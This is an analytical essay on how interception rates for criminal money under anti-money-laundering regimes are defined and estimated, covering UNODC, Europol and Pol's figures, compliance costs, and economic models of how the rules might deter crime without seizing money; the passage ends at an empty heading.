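# How much criminal money anti-money-laundering regimes intercept

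## What is being measured when criminal money is intercepted

Money laundering is handling the proceeds of crime, whether money or property, to hide where they came from or who owns them. An anti-money-laundering (AML) regime is the set of laws, customer checks, reporting duties, supervisors and police powers that a state uses to try to keep such money out of the financial system. Most of these regimes grew out of the drug policy of the late 1980s, when cartels had become rich enough to corrupt whole regions. According to *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), a UN convention of 1988 required its parties to criminalise laundering drug money, and later agreements extended the requirement to the proceeds of serious crime in general. Officials and academics have since estimated the share of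 criminal money that the authorities take. Most of their estimates fall between a small fraction of 1 percent and about 2 percent, and they depend heavily on what each author chose to count.

Under an AML regime, banks, and in many countries also estate agents, accountants, lawyers and dealers in precious metals, must establish who their customers are and keep records of their transactions. A firm that suspects criminal money must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national office that analyses these reports and gives investigators whatever may be useful. Supervisors check that firms comply, and confiscation law lets courts take the money. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standard in its Recommendations (FATF, 2012), which it last amended in June 2026.

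### One sum, from sale to collection

Suppose a drug dealer takes in 1,000,000 (in any currency) in a year. The drug dealing is the predicate offence, the legal term for the crime that produced the money. The 1,000,000 is the criminal proceeds, which here means gross revenue, before the dealer pays his supplier and couriers. If those payments total 500,000, his profit is 500,000.

Profit depends on whether one counts a single dealer or the whole trade. A dealer's payment to his supplier is a cost to the dealer but income to the supplier, so most costs cancel out across the whole trade. UNODC estimated that worldwide retail sales of cocaine in 2009 were $85 billion and gross profits were $84 billion, because production cost only about $1 billion.

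The dealer spends 250,000 of his profit on rent, restaurants and holidays. He wants to keep the other 250,000, so he needs it to look lawful. Making it look lawful is laundering in the everyday sense, but the legal sense is wider. The Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (United Nations, 2000) requires states to criminalise the conversion, transfer or disguise of property by people who know it comes from crime and, as far as their legal systems allow, its acquisition, possession or use. Under such a law, a friend who knowingly accepts a car that the dealer bought with drug money commits laundering, although nobody has hidden anything. The treaty also lets a state exempt the person who committed the crime that produced the money (the predicate offence), if its basic legal principles require that. Whether the dealer launders money when he pays his rent therefore depends on the country.

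Estimates of "laundered money" usually have to use a simpler measure. For cocaine, UNODC assumed that each trafficker consumed earnings up to a threshold, which it set at income per head minus savings, and counted only earnings above that threshold as available for laundering.

Now a bank notices that the payments into the account of the dealer's business partner do not fit what it knows about him. It files a SAR. The FIU links the report to other information and passes it to the police, who find 10,000 in the partner's account and then the dealer's car, worth another 10,000. They never find the remaining 230,000.

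No court has convicted anyone yet, so the authorities can only stop the assets from moving. Freezing, seizure and restraint are provisional measures that prevent the owner from selling or spending the property while the case runs. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) recommends that authorities be able to get such orders without warning the suspect, who might otherwise hide or spend the money first. At this stage, 20,000 enters the statistics as frozen or seized.

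Confiscation takes assets permanently, through a final court order. An order that follows a conviction, as this dealer's does, is either object-based or value-based. Object-based confiscation takes a particular asset with a proven link to the offence. In value-based confiscation, the court calculates what the offender gained and can enforce that sum against anything he owns. English courts use the value-based method, as the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explains in its *User guide to Asset recovery statistics* (2025). The judge decides how much the offender benefited, which for this dealer might be the full 1,000,000, and separately how much of that the state can recover from him. The order is for the recoverable amount. Here the court accepts that the money in the account is the partner's own savings and releases it. It orders the dealer to pay 10,000, the value of his car.

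If the dealer had fled before trial, the state could have tried civil forfeiture, which takes assets a court judges to be criminal without convicting their owner. In England and Wales, the prosecuting authority has to show only that the assets more likely than not came from crime. FATF counts this as confiscation too, calling it non-conviction-based confiscation, and now requires every country to have some form of it.

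After a court makes an order, the state still has to collect the money. The car sells for 5,000 after three years in a police compound. The recovery is the money the state has received, so it is 5,000. The dealer still owes the other 5,000. In England and Wales, he would owe interest on it after the deadline and could face extra time in prison for refusing to pay.

### The interception rate

The interception rate is a fraction:

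**interception rate = value seized, confiscated or recovered in a period ÷ estimated criminal proceeds, or laundered money, in the same period**

In 2011 UNODC used the phrase to mean seized and frozen money divided by laundered money, and put the global rate at probably around 0.2 percent. Other authors divide different quantities, because each "or" in the definition allows a choice, and the dealer's case alone yields nine rates.

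| | Gross proceeds (1,000,000) | Profit (500,000) | Laundered money (250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or seized (20,000) | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Confiscated (10,000) | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Recovered (5,000) | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

All nine ratios are correct, and the highest is sixteen times the lowest, even though the bank, the police and the dealer did the same things in every case. The bottom row measures how much poorer the state makes criminals, and the best ratio in it for this purpose is probably recovered money divided by profit. Frozen money divided by laundered money measures how much of the money being moved the authorities stop, at least temporarily.

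Real numerators differ about as much as the invented ones. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016), a survey of the offices that trace criminal assets in the European Union, estimated that only about half of what member states freeze or seize is later confiscated. Some of the rest is returned to victims before the trial ends, so it isn't counted as confiscated even though the criminal has lost it. In the British figures for the year to March 2026, from the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026), assets restrained, seized or frozen came to £1.1 billion and money received came to £345.3 million.

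The denominator also depends on which crimes it includes. UNODC put laundered money at 2.7 percent of the world's gross domestic product (GDP). It noted that including tax and customs offences would move the estimate towards 5 percent or perhaps beyond, while counting only transnational crime would cut it to around 1 percent. For the same seizures, the interception rate would vary about fivefold across that range. Using laundered money as the denominator also creates a mismatch, because cash that police seize from a home may never have been laundered, so the numerator can include money that the denominator leaves out.

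Europol got the direction of one of these effects wrong when it compared its rates with UNODC's. Its survey estimated that 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds in the EU were seized or frozen and 1.1 percent were confiscated. In a footnote, it explained that these rates were higher than UNODC's because it had divided by all proceeds, while UNODC had divided only by the laundered part. But all proceeds are a larger total than the laundered part, so this difference should have made Europol's rates lower.

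The gap of roughly ten to one has other causes. Europol took its estimate of proceeds from a study of illicit markets that put them at 0.9 percent of the EU's GDP, a third of the share that UNODC assumed for laundered money worldwide. This narrower measure of what criminals earn accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of three or so comes from the amounts seized, which were 0.018 percent of the EU's GDP by Europol's estimate and about 0.005 percent of the world's GDP by UNODC's rate. That difference may reflect more seizing in Europe.

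### This year's seizures and earlier years' crimes

The definition requires the numerator and denominator to cover the same period, but in practice they seldom do. Suppose the dealer sold his drugs in 2020, the police froze the assets in 2021, and the court made its order in 2024 and sold the car in 2025. This would not be unusually slow. Europol estimates that confiscated property was typically frozen or seized three to six years earlier, and the Home Office warns that part of each year's receipts comes from the orders and seizures of previous years.

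An analyst who divides 2025 recoveries by 2025 drug sales is therefore comparing two different sets of crimes. If sales have doubled since 2020, from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, the 5,000 from the car gives a rate of 0.25 percent, even though it was 0.5 percent of the 2020 sales. The measured rate falls when crime grows and rises when crime declines, even if the police work exactly as before.

A related confusion is between flows and accumulated wealth. Proceeds are a flow, measured per year, while wealth is a stock, measured at a given date. If the dealer keeps up his trade for ten years and puts 250,000 into houses each year, he ends with houses worth 2,500,000 (leaving aside changes in house prices). Suppose the police seize one house worth 500,000 in the tenth year. They have taken a fifth of his wealth, a twentieth of his gross proceeds over the decade, half of his gross proceeds for that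 year, and 200 percent of the money he laundered that year. The last figure is absurd as a measure of success because it divides wealth accumulated over more than one year by a single year's flow.

The distortion is milder in national totals, which mix cases of all ages, but it remains. Some offices that answered Europol's survey reported the stock of assets they were holding rather than the amount taken each year, so Europol could not add up the figures for 2010 to 2014.

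Adding the stages together would count the same assets more than once. The 20,000 frozen, the 10,000 ordered and the 5,000 recovered all concern one car and one bank account, at different dates. Dividing one stage's total by another's for the same year can also mislead, because the totals cover different cases. In Britain, a court can order confiscation without any earlier restraint.

### Confiscation in general and AML rules in particular

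The police could have started the investigation on a tip from an informant instead of a bank's report, searched the dealer's flat for drugs and found 20,000 in banknotes. The annual statistics would still show 20,000 seized, even though no firm had checked a customer or filed a SAR and the FIU had not been involved.

Confiscation law applies to the proceeds of crime however the police find them. AML rules in the narrower sense, meaning customer checks and reporting duties, are one way of finding them. FATF treats asset recovery as a critical component of the whole AML system, which makes sense for a body that wants governments to organise the two together. But an interception rate then includes money recovered through ordinary police work as well as through AML rules. If the authorities recover 1 percent of criminal proceeds, bank reports account for at most that 1 percent, and possibly much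 less. Some of the recovered money may not even come from crime, since a British offender can pay a confiscation order out of lawful assets, and a relative can pay it for him.

The rate can also understate what the rules do. According to UNODC, the main reason for AML laws is that they let the authorities follow the money trail, detect the underlying crimes and dismantle the groups behind them. If a SAR leads to a dealer's imprisonment but his money stays hidden, the case adds nothing to the numerator. Deterrence is even harder to detect. If half of all dealers quit for fear of being caught, and criminal proceeds and seizures both halved as a result, the rate would not change. An observer could also mistake displacement for deterrence, because criminals may respond to enforcement by changing the place, method or type of crime or laundering, without a matching fall in the total.

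Critics and defenders of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules agree that the sums intercepted are small. When announcing its guidance, FATF (2025) acknowledged that states appear to confiscate a very low percentage of criminal assets, and that more than 80 percent of jurisdictions show only low or moderate effectiveness in recovering them. Critics conclude that AML rules fail at their purpose and cost a great deal. Defenders reply that the rules deter or disrupt crime in ways that cannot be measured by counting seized money.

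## The case that anti-money-laundering rules stop almost nothing

The calculation that critics cite most often fills two sentences of UNODC's 2011 report. Pietschmann and Walker, who prepared the report, took figures that the US State Department had collected on 62 countries. In 38 of them, the authorities had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering, more than 80 percent of it in North America. Their best estimate of the money laundered worldwide, which they reached by pooling earlier studies, was $1.6 trillion. So:

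**$3.1 billion ÷ $1,600 billion = 0.19 percent**

They rounded this to 0.2 percent.

This rate is too low because it compares seizures in 38 countries with laundering in the whole world. The other 24 countries in the sample added nothing to the total, either because they had seized nothing or because they had no figures, and countries outside the sample were not counted. North America seized at least $2.5 billion of the total, which leaves at most about $600 million for everyone else. But if Europol was right that EU states freeze or seize about 0.018 percent of their GDP each year, the EU alone was taking about $3 billion a year in the early 2010s. Adding that to the North American money would bring the world rate to about a third of 1 percent, so missing data probably explains some of the apparent difference between Europe's rate and the world's. To reach 1 percent, the world outside North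 America would have had to seize more than twenty times what the State Department recorded there.

UNODC also compared seizures from 2010, or the latest year available for each country, with laundering in 2009, but this mismatch probably distorts the result less. Its American sources included the accounts of the Justice and Treasury departments' forfeiture funds. Those funds receive property that the government has taken permanently, so part of UNODC's "seized" total probably covers only the seizures that ended in forfeiture. The amount laundered is also uncertain. UNODC's range of 2.1 to 4 percent of world GDP gives seizure rates from 0.25 percent down to 0.13 percent.

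These figures describe 2009 and 2010. Kathryn Judge, a legal scholar at Columbia, and Anil Kashyap, an economist at Chicago, still had to rely on the UNODC figure when they assessed the American regime in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). They note that it is more than a decade old and still widely cited. There are newer estimates of criminal income. Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, puts the proceeds of international crime at about $4 trillion a year, excluding tax evasion, and says that law enforcement recovers less than 1 percent. The Economist's *The war against money laundering is being lost* (2021) quotes an estimate by John Cusack, a former chair of a banking association that helps develop AML standards, of $5.8 trillion of financial crime in 2018. But it still uses UNODC's figure for the share intercepted. Nobody seems to have done a proper new count of the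 world's seizures, which would need the cooperation of some two hundred governments.

### Pol's calculations

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher and former lawyer, has done the most to build this case on the small percentage of criminal money intercepted. In *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol (2018) used interception rates, which he calls interdiction rates, as an "interim proxy effectiveness indicator". He compared each country's own estimate of its criminal proceeds with what the police had taken. The study's press release, *Anti-money laundering rules "almost completely ineffective"* (Scoop), lists Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The rates ran from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. New Zealand had the highest, but Pol noted that its official estimate of criminal money left out important kinds of crime, so the true rate was lower.

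Pol also used these countries to test a claim governments often make, that the rules would work much better if they covered lawyers, accountants and estate agents as well as banks. When he did his research, Britain's rules covered all three professions, Canada's covered some of them, Australia's covered none, and New Zealand imposed limited duties. He found no corresponding differences in interception.

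That is weak evidence about the professions. The highest rate is 33 times the lowest, and the national crime estimates behind the rates cover different offences. New Zealand's rate may be high only because its estimate covered fewer offences. With only four countries to compare, differences that large could easily hide a real benefit from regulating lawyers. The study is better evidence that no country in it took more than a few percent.

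Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, looked at the whole world rather than single countries. The paper's subtitle raises the question of whether AML is the world's least effective policy experiment. Its central calculation, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), is that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1 percent.

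Both inputs come from existing figures. For recoveries, Pol used Europol's survey and the accounts of the two American forfeiture funds, which UNODC had also used. His $3 trillion matches UNODC's estimate that criminal proceeds equal 3.6 percent of world GDP, applied to 2017 GDP of about $80 trillion. If he calculated it that way, the 2020 figure is largely an update of the 2011 figure.

| | Money taken | Divided by | Rate |
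|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC, world, 2009–10 | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion laundered | 0.2% |
| The same seizures | $3.1 billion seized | $2.1 trillion, all proceeds | 0.15% |
| Pol, world, 2020 paper | $3 billion intercepted | $3 trillion, all proceeds | 0.1% |
| Pol, United States, 2014 | $4.4–4.6 billion forfeited | $364 billion, financial crime and drugs only | 1.2–1.3% |

The amount of money taken hardly changed between the 0.2 percent estimate and the 0.1 percent one, so the fall is not evidence that enforcement worsened over the decade. The denominator nearly doubled, partly because Pol divided by all criminal proceeds where UNODC had divided by laundered money, and partly because the world economy grew and the method assumes that crime grows with it. In a 2021 interview for the Stephan Livera Podcast, *The ineffectiveness of AML*, Pol said that even UNODC's own data, read together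 with Europol's later work, probably give 0.1 percent. One way to reach that figure is to divide the seizures by all proceeds, which gives 0.15 percent, and then allow for Europol's finding that only about half of what authorities seize is later confiscated.

Pol's lowest figure is harder to reconstruct. In the 2020 paper, he claims that criminals keep up to 99.95 percent of their proceeds, which leaves the state 0.05 percent. But $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion is 0.1 percent. Reaching 0.05 percent would take half the recoveries or twice the criminal income, roughly Cusack's $5.8 trillion. The paper's "up to" also makes 99.95 percent the pessimistic end of a range. In the later podcast, Pol dropped those words and gave 0.05 percent as his latest result.

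A world total of $3 billion also looks low. In *Ron Pol details his research*, an article about the 2018 study for a New Zealand news site, he worked out an American rate from FATF's evaluation of the United States, and the forfeitures in that calculation, $4.4 to $4.6 billion in 2014, are larger than his later figure for the whole world. He did warn that they fluctuate from year to year. Judge and Kashyap quote a statement by the criminal investigators of the US tax authority that cases connected with bank reports had led to $7.7 billion of seizures over three years, which is more than $2.5 billion a year for a single agency. (The same cases produced only $225 million in forfeitures, so the choice of stage matters a great deal here.)

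If the authorities take $6 billion a year, the rate is again 0.2 percent. If they take $30 billion, ten times Pol's figure, it is 1 percent. Pol concedes in the 2020 paper that the data are poorly validated and the methods inconsistent, so his findings cannot be definitive. The critics' argument doesn't require a definitive figure, because even a tenfold error would leave criminals with about 99 percent of the money.

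### What the rules cost

Pol also estimated in 2020 that complying with the rules costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. He counted another $8 billion a year in penalties, which matches a compliance-software firm's tally of the fines that regulators imposed in 2019.

Pol's sources include surveys by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance tools. Its *Anti-money laundering compliance costs U.S. financial services firms $25.3 billion per year* (2018) is based on answers from just over 150 decision-makers at banks, investment firms, asset managers and insurers. FF News' *Anti-Money Laundering Compliance costs of $83.5 Billion a Year* reports the company's European result, which is based on interviews with 250 compliance executives in five countries. The two totals add up to about $109 billion, so most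 of the $300 billion must come from other surveys or from extrapolation to the rest of the world.

LexisNexis has since published worldwide totals, which Judge and Kashyap cite as $214 billion for 2020 and $274 billion for 2022, both for financial institutions only. Pol's figure was well above LexisNexis's for the year he published, although his also covers other businesses. The journalist Oliver Bullough uses a lower number in a recent book, $200 billion a year according to *Figuring out why money laundering wins*, a podcast from ACAMS, the professional body for compliance staff. Academic research has not settled on a figure. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who published an 86-page review of the evidence in 2025, write only that the cost is "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars globally", according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

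American estimates show how uncertain these cost figures are. In 2016 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that considers the rules clearly not cost-effective, put their annual cost in the United States at $4.8 to $8 billion. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Money laundering laws ineffective and expensive* quotes that finding with approval. LexisNexis's 2018 estimate was three to five times higher. Heritage had good reason to find a large cost, so its lower figure deserves some weight. American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2019) cites a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, which found that participating banks spent $2.4 billion and employed 14,000 people to meet AML requirements.

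American forfeitures in 2014 came to about $4.5 billion. The rules cost between one and two times that amount on Heritage's estimate, and between five and six times on LexisNexis's, both far below the global ratio of a hundred. The United States forfeits much more than other countries, so the ratio for the rest of the world is surely higher. But the hundredfold ratio combines one of the highest available estimates of costs with a very low estimate of recoveries. With costs of $200 billion and recoveries of $6 billion, the ratio is about 33.

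The cost figures also include some money that banks would spend without AML rules. Judge and Kashyap point out that banks run AML checks as part of a wider compliance operation, which makes the cost of AML alone hard to isolate, and LexisNexis's worldwide total covers all "financial crime compliance". Banks use the same staff and systems to enforce economic sanctions. They would also want to know something about their customers even if no law required it, if only to avoid being defrauded.

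It is also odd to weigh recoveries against costs. Confiscating a dealer's house transfers it to the state without making society richer, whereas employing a bank analyst to review alerts for a year uses up a year of that person's work. People don't judge a fraud squad by whether its confiscations cover its salaries, because they want it to reduce fraud. Pol seems to agree. He said in the 2021 interview that cost-effectiveness did not particularly concern him, and that he cared about whether the rules have any effect on crime.

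### From small seizures to a failed policy

Laid out in steps, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. States take a tiny share of criminal money.
2. AML rules exist to reduce serious crime committed for profit.
3. The share of criminal money taken shows how well the rules do that.
4. So the rules do almost nothing to reduce such crime.
5. They cost far more than they bring in.
6. A policy that does almost nothing for its purpose, at great cost, has failed.

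Hardly anyone disputes that the rules are expensive or that they intercept only a tiny share of criminal money. People disagree about whether that share measures success, and their answers depend largely on what they think the rules are for.

Pol says that when he presents his figures, someone usually objects that the rules are meant to combat laundering, not crime. In the article on his 2018 study, he answers that laundering matters only because of the crime behind it. Moving money is harmless in itself, he argues, and there would be no reason to have the rules if they did nothing about drug dealing, fraud or trafficking. This seems right, but officials disagree about what the rules are for. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, reports that policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors across the EU named a range of purposes besides reducing laundering.

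Pol uses the share of criminal money taken mainly because the authorities offer no better measure. He distinguishes outputs, such as arrests, prosecutions and seized cars, from outcomes, meaning less crime and less harm from it. An AML investigation can ruin a gang, and officials can truthfully announce a steady run of such successes, but together they are about the size of a rounding error in the criminal economy. *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), also by Pol, argues that what FATF's method for evaluating countries calls outcomes are really outputs and activities. A country can therefore do well by prosecuting more launderers without showing that anyone committed fewer crimes. In *A criminal asked to design anti money laundering laws would probably keep our current ones* (The Conversation, 2019), Pol compared the rules to a stack of colanders meant to catch water, to which governments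 keep adding more.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap. It reported that some of the government's strategies against illicit finance lack clearly defined goals, and that the agencies leading them do not regularly collect and assess performance information tied to goals. Treasury's 2024 strategy alone lists more than 120 benchmarks. Activity is easy to count, though, and Judge and Kashyap record that American firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022.

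This gives the critics a stronger argument than the one in the list because it doesn't rely on the contested premise. Governments have imposed costs of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars a year on everyone who uses a bank. After more than thirty years, they should be able to show that crime has fallen as a result, or at least that laundering has become harder. If they cannot, the burden of proof falls on them, whatever the seizure rate. Nazzari and Reuter's review supports this version most directly. They find no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. They blame rich countries for not applying parts of the system they pressed on others, large banks for repeatedly breaking the rules, and supervisors for doing too little about it.

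But a lack of evidence that the rules work is weaker than evidence that they fail. If governments have not collected the data that would show an effect, a reviewer will find none, whether or not it exists. Nazzari and Reuter also found evidence that the system helps investigators build cases against criminal enterprises.

Judge and Kashyap accept most of the critics' facts but do not draw the same conclusion. They write that the system performs "abysmally" when judged by the share of money it captures. (They call Europol's 1.1 percent the highest estimate, but Europol's rate for seizures was twice that, and Pol had found 3.3 percent in New Zealand.) They add that this measure is only partial, because the total volume of criminal money is largely conjecture and a system that deterred most criminals would have little left to seize.

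Judge and Kashyap therefore look at other evidence. A GAO survey of more than 5,000 staff at six federal law enforcement agencies found that most respondents at each agency used AML reports to start or assist investigations. But documents leaked from the US FIU in 2020 revealed serious compliance weaknesses at five of the largest global banks, which are among the most closely supervised firms in the system. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the regime is clearly better than none but falls far short of what it could do. Their evidence that it is better than none is mainly that investigators use the reports, which is an output in Pol's sense. This makes it hard to defend the claim that the rules do nothing, but it does not show how much crime they prevent.

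Few of these critics want to abolish the rules. Pol thinks FATF is well placed to lead a redesign. Judge and Kashyap propose starting with a review of the whole American system, conducted partly by outsiders. Bullough faults governments for handing the job to private firms instead of giving police and courts more money and power. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes a more modest proposal that American regulators have since made. Banks would have more freedom to choose which risks to focus on, and regulators would take enforcement action only over serious or systemic failures, after consulting the FIU. These changes could reduce what banks spend on compliance even if the authorities recovered no more criminal money.

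## The case that seizure figures miss what the rules achieve

Defenders of AML rules can accept the critics' figures because they assess the rules by other aims. Judge and Kashyap list the most commonly cited ones: helping the police detect, prosecute and ideally deter crime; fighting corruption; cutting off money for terrorism; and protecting the integrity of the financial system. Capturing a large share of criminal proceeds isn't on the list, though it might serve some of those aims.

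In terrorism cases, the sums are especially poor guides to what is at stake. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, put the cost of the Madrid bombings of 2004 at no more than about $15,000. If a bank's report had stopped that attack, it would have added at most $15,000 to a world total of seizures that UNODC counted in billions. (They doubt that controls can reliably catch such small amounts, and expect more from the leads that financial records give the police.)

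### How the rules could reduce crime without seizing money

*Chasing Dirty Money* (Reuter and Truman, 2004) developed a framework for assessing the anti-money-laundering regime. Levi and Reuter, whose essay draws heavily on that book, judge the rules as Pol does, by their effect on predicate offences, perhaps weighted by the harm those offences do. Customer checks can make a crime harder to carry out or less rewarding, and suspicious activity reports can help the police after the crime. Defenders can point to four ways the rules might reduce crime.

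The rules may prevent some crimes. A dealer who cannot pay his foreign supplier gets no drugs to sell, and an employee may decide against embezzling money he could never use. Nobody records these prevented crimes, and they leave no proceeds to seize.

The rules may also make criminal money more expensive to use. Before the United States passed its Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, criminals could deposit any amount of cash in a local bank without being questioned, so laundering cost them little. Now some of them have to pay a professional to take a risk. Bankers and accountants have careers to lose, so even a modest chance of punishment may deter many of them, and the rest will want higher fees. Levi and Reuter imagine a high-level dealer who sells cocaine at $10,000 a kilogram and takes in $10 million a year, which only just compensates him for his costs and risks. If a launderer starts to charge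 him 10 percent, he keeps $9 million. To be as well off as before on the same sales, he would have to charge about $11,100 a kilogram. Drug users would then pay more and buy less, even though the state had seized nothing.

Financial reports can supply evidence as well. A SAR may link a suspect to a crime or reveal an account that the police did not know about. Some organisers keep away from the crimes they profit from, and a laundering charge may be the only way to convict them. Even when the police would have caught the same people anyway, the reports may reduce the cost of doing so. In *Corruption and Anti‐Money‐Laundering Systems*, Sharman (2008) argues that AML systems in developing countries give the authorities more financial intelligence, stronger confiscation powers and easier cooperation with other states. He considers these systems potentially a highly effective tool against corruption,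 but sees little sign that anyone is bringing corruption under control.

Finally, the rules may push offenders into slower or riskier methods. Someone who avoids banks may have to store a large amount of cash, which attracts both the police and other criminals. Money he cannot touch for three years is also worth less to him than money he can spend today. Such displacement isn't necessarily a failure of the rules, because the offender is worse off if the new method is slower, riskier or more expensive than the old one.

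### When a crime pays

Economists usually model an offender as someone who weighs his expected gains against his expected losses, an approach Gary Becker set out in 1968. *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering* (Ferwerda 2008, published as a journal article in 2009) extended Becker's model to laundering. In the extended model, a criminal has to launder his profits before he can enjoy them, and laundering is a second crime. If a court doesn't convict him of the original offence straight away, he pays to launder the money and risks a conviction for laundering. The laundering case may then expose the original offence too.

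Suppose that courts convict 10 percent of dealers directly and 5 percent of the rest for laundering, and that half of the laundering cases also lead to a conviction for dealing. A dealer's chance of being convicted of dealing then rises from 10 to 12.25 percent, and the chance of any conviction is 14.5 percent. Ferwerda shows that crime becomes less attractive when any of four things increases: the chance of a laundering conviction, the sentence for laundering, the chance that a laundering case leads back to the original crime, and the cost of laundering.

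Confiscation has no term of its own in this model, so the rules could in theory deter crime even if the state never took any money. A simpler model that includes confiscation shows how much the interception rate might matter. A crime pays if:

**(1 − q)(1 − c)R > pF + other costs**

Here R is the gross revenue from the crime and q is the share the state confiscates. Laundering costs the offender a share c of what remains, through fees, delays and losses. p is the chance of punishment, and F is the punishment's severity, measured as the sum he would pay to avoid it. His other costs include supplies and the lawful income he gives up.

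A hypothetical dealer has revenue of 1,000,000. He pays 500,000 to his supplier and couriers, and he counts the lawful wages he gives up and the danger of violence as another 250,000 in costs. He faces a 10 percent chance of a punishment that he would pay 2,000,000 to avoid, which counts as a cost of 200,000 in the model. The state confiscates 1 percent of his revenue, and laundering costs him nothing.

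| | Revenue he keeps | Punishment and other costs | Gain from the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 990,000 | 950,000 | 40,000 |
| Confiscation rises from 1% to 2% | 980,000 | 950,000 | 30,000 |
| Laundering cost rises from 0 to 5% | 940,500 | 950,000 | −9,500 |
| Chance of punishment rises from 10% to 13% | 990,000 | 1,010,000 | −20,000 |

The dealer carries on if the state doubles the share it confiscates from 1 percent to 2. But he is better off quitting if laundering starts to cost 5 percent or his chance of punishment rises by three percentage points, even with confiscation still at 1 percent. Confiscation alone would have to rise to about 6 percent to have the same effect as the laundering cost.

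But this dealer was already close to quitting. If he didn't mind the danger and had no lawful job to go to, his other costs would be 500,000 and he would start with a gain of 290,000. The higher laundering cost and the higher risk of punishment would reduce that gain to 180,500, and he would stay in business. How much crime the rules prevent therefore depends on how many offenders are close to quitting, which nobody knows.

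AML law can also raise F. Judge and Kashyap cite research by the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar on the United States in the 1990s, where prosecutors often added laundering charges to low-level drug charges, which led to much longer sentences. In the model, this counts as deterrence, but Judge and Kashyap treat it as an example of the excessive criminalisation of the period.

### How large the hidden effects could be

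The inequality applies the cost of laundering to all the revenue the dealer keeps. If he launders only 250,000, as in the opening example, a 5 percent fee costs him 12,500, or 1.25 percent of his revenue. He would still gain 27,500 from the crime.

Levi and Reuter estimate that if launderers raised their charge from 10 to 15 percent, drug prices would rise by at most 1.25 percent. Only high-level dealers need launderers, and they receive at most a quarter of all drug revenue, so the extra 5 percent would apply only to that share. Most of the rest goes to people who earn too little to need the service. Retail dealers in Washington, DC, for example, made about $28,000 a year on average in 1988, at the peak of the crack market. Levi and Reuter conclude only that drug prices cannot be used to judge whether the rules work, because no existing monitoring system would detect so small a change. But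 their calculation also suggests that even a large increase in laundering costs would have little effect on drug use. The effect could be larger for crimes such as grand corruption, where a few people receive most of the money.

Offenders can also spend criminal money without paying to launder it. Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, adds the value of this option to the usual model. Suppose a dirty dollar is worth 80 cents to an offender and a clean one is worth a full dollar. He will pay at most 20 cents to launder it, so the rules cannot cost him more than 20 percent of his money by making laundering more expensive, however strict they are. In Haak's model, stricter rules move criminals from laundering money to spending it directly, which weakens the rules' effect on crime.

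This also makes the amount of laundering a poor guide to the amount of crime. If offenders launder half as much and spend the rest without laundering it, an interception rate based on laundered money doubles, even though the police have seized no more money and crime may not have fallen.

The risk of punishment for laundering seems low too. Levi and Reuter roughly estimated this risk for the United States, which convicted about 2,000 people of laundering a year. They assumed that $300 billion was laundered annually and that the average launderer handled $10 million, which implies 30,000 launderers and a 6.7 percent chance of conviction. They thought these assumptions were generous to the regime, and found it plausible that the risk of prison was below one in twenty. By comparison, they cite an estimate of 25 to 30 percent for cocaine sellers in the late 1980s. Reuter said at an event for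 the 2004 book that it was "hard to see that the regime has made money laundering any riskier" (Gomez 2004, *Campaign Against Money Laundering Needs Boost, Experts Say*).

The 6.7 percent figure is about as fragile as the interception rates. The risk would be 20 percent if Americans laundered $100 billion a year, and 0.7 percent if the average launderer handled only $1 million. The calculation also leaves out drug dealers convicted only of dealing, on evidence that began with a bank's report. Levi and Reuter call the lack of data on such cases a major omission, and these cases matter most to anyone who defends the rules as a source of evidence. On the other hand, many criminals launder their own money, and convicting them of laundering may only add a charge against someone the police had already caught.

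### What would count as evidence

Each of the four channels implies something that researchers could in principle observe.

| Channel | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that never happen | After rules tighten, crimes that depend on laundering fall compared with crimes that don't | Both kinds of crime follow the same path, or crime rises just as much in a neighbouring country |
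| Higher laundering costs | Launderers charge more and handle less money | Fees stay flat, or offenders spend the money without laundering it |
| Evidence for convictions | Courts convict people whom the police would have missed without financial reports | The reports mostly name people already under investigation, and add little to those cases |
| Slower or riskier methods | Offenders wait longer for their money, or lose more of it | Offenders switch quickly to methods that cost no more |

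Even good data on launderers' fees could mislead. Levi and Reuter point out that arresting launderers should push fees up, while police stings against their customers reduce demand and push fees down. Fees may also fall because customers settle for less reliable launderers. Lower fees could therefore mean that enforcement is working or that it is failing, and researchers would also need to know how much money launderers were handling.

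For a similar reason, individual successes are weak evidence. American officials have published many cases of serious criminals who broke AML rules, but have not made clear how many of them the police would have caught for other crimes. Ferwerda's theory also has a gap, because he tested it against crime rates in 17 developed countries but had to assume that stricter AML policy raises the risks and costs in his model.

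### The critics' reply

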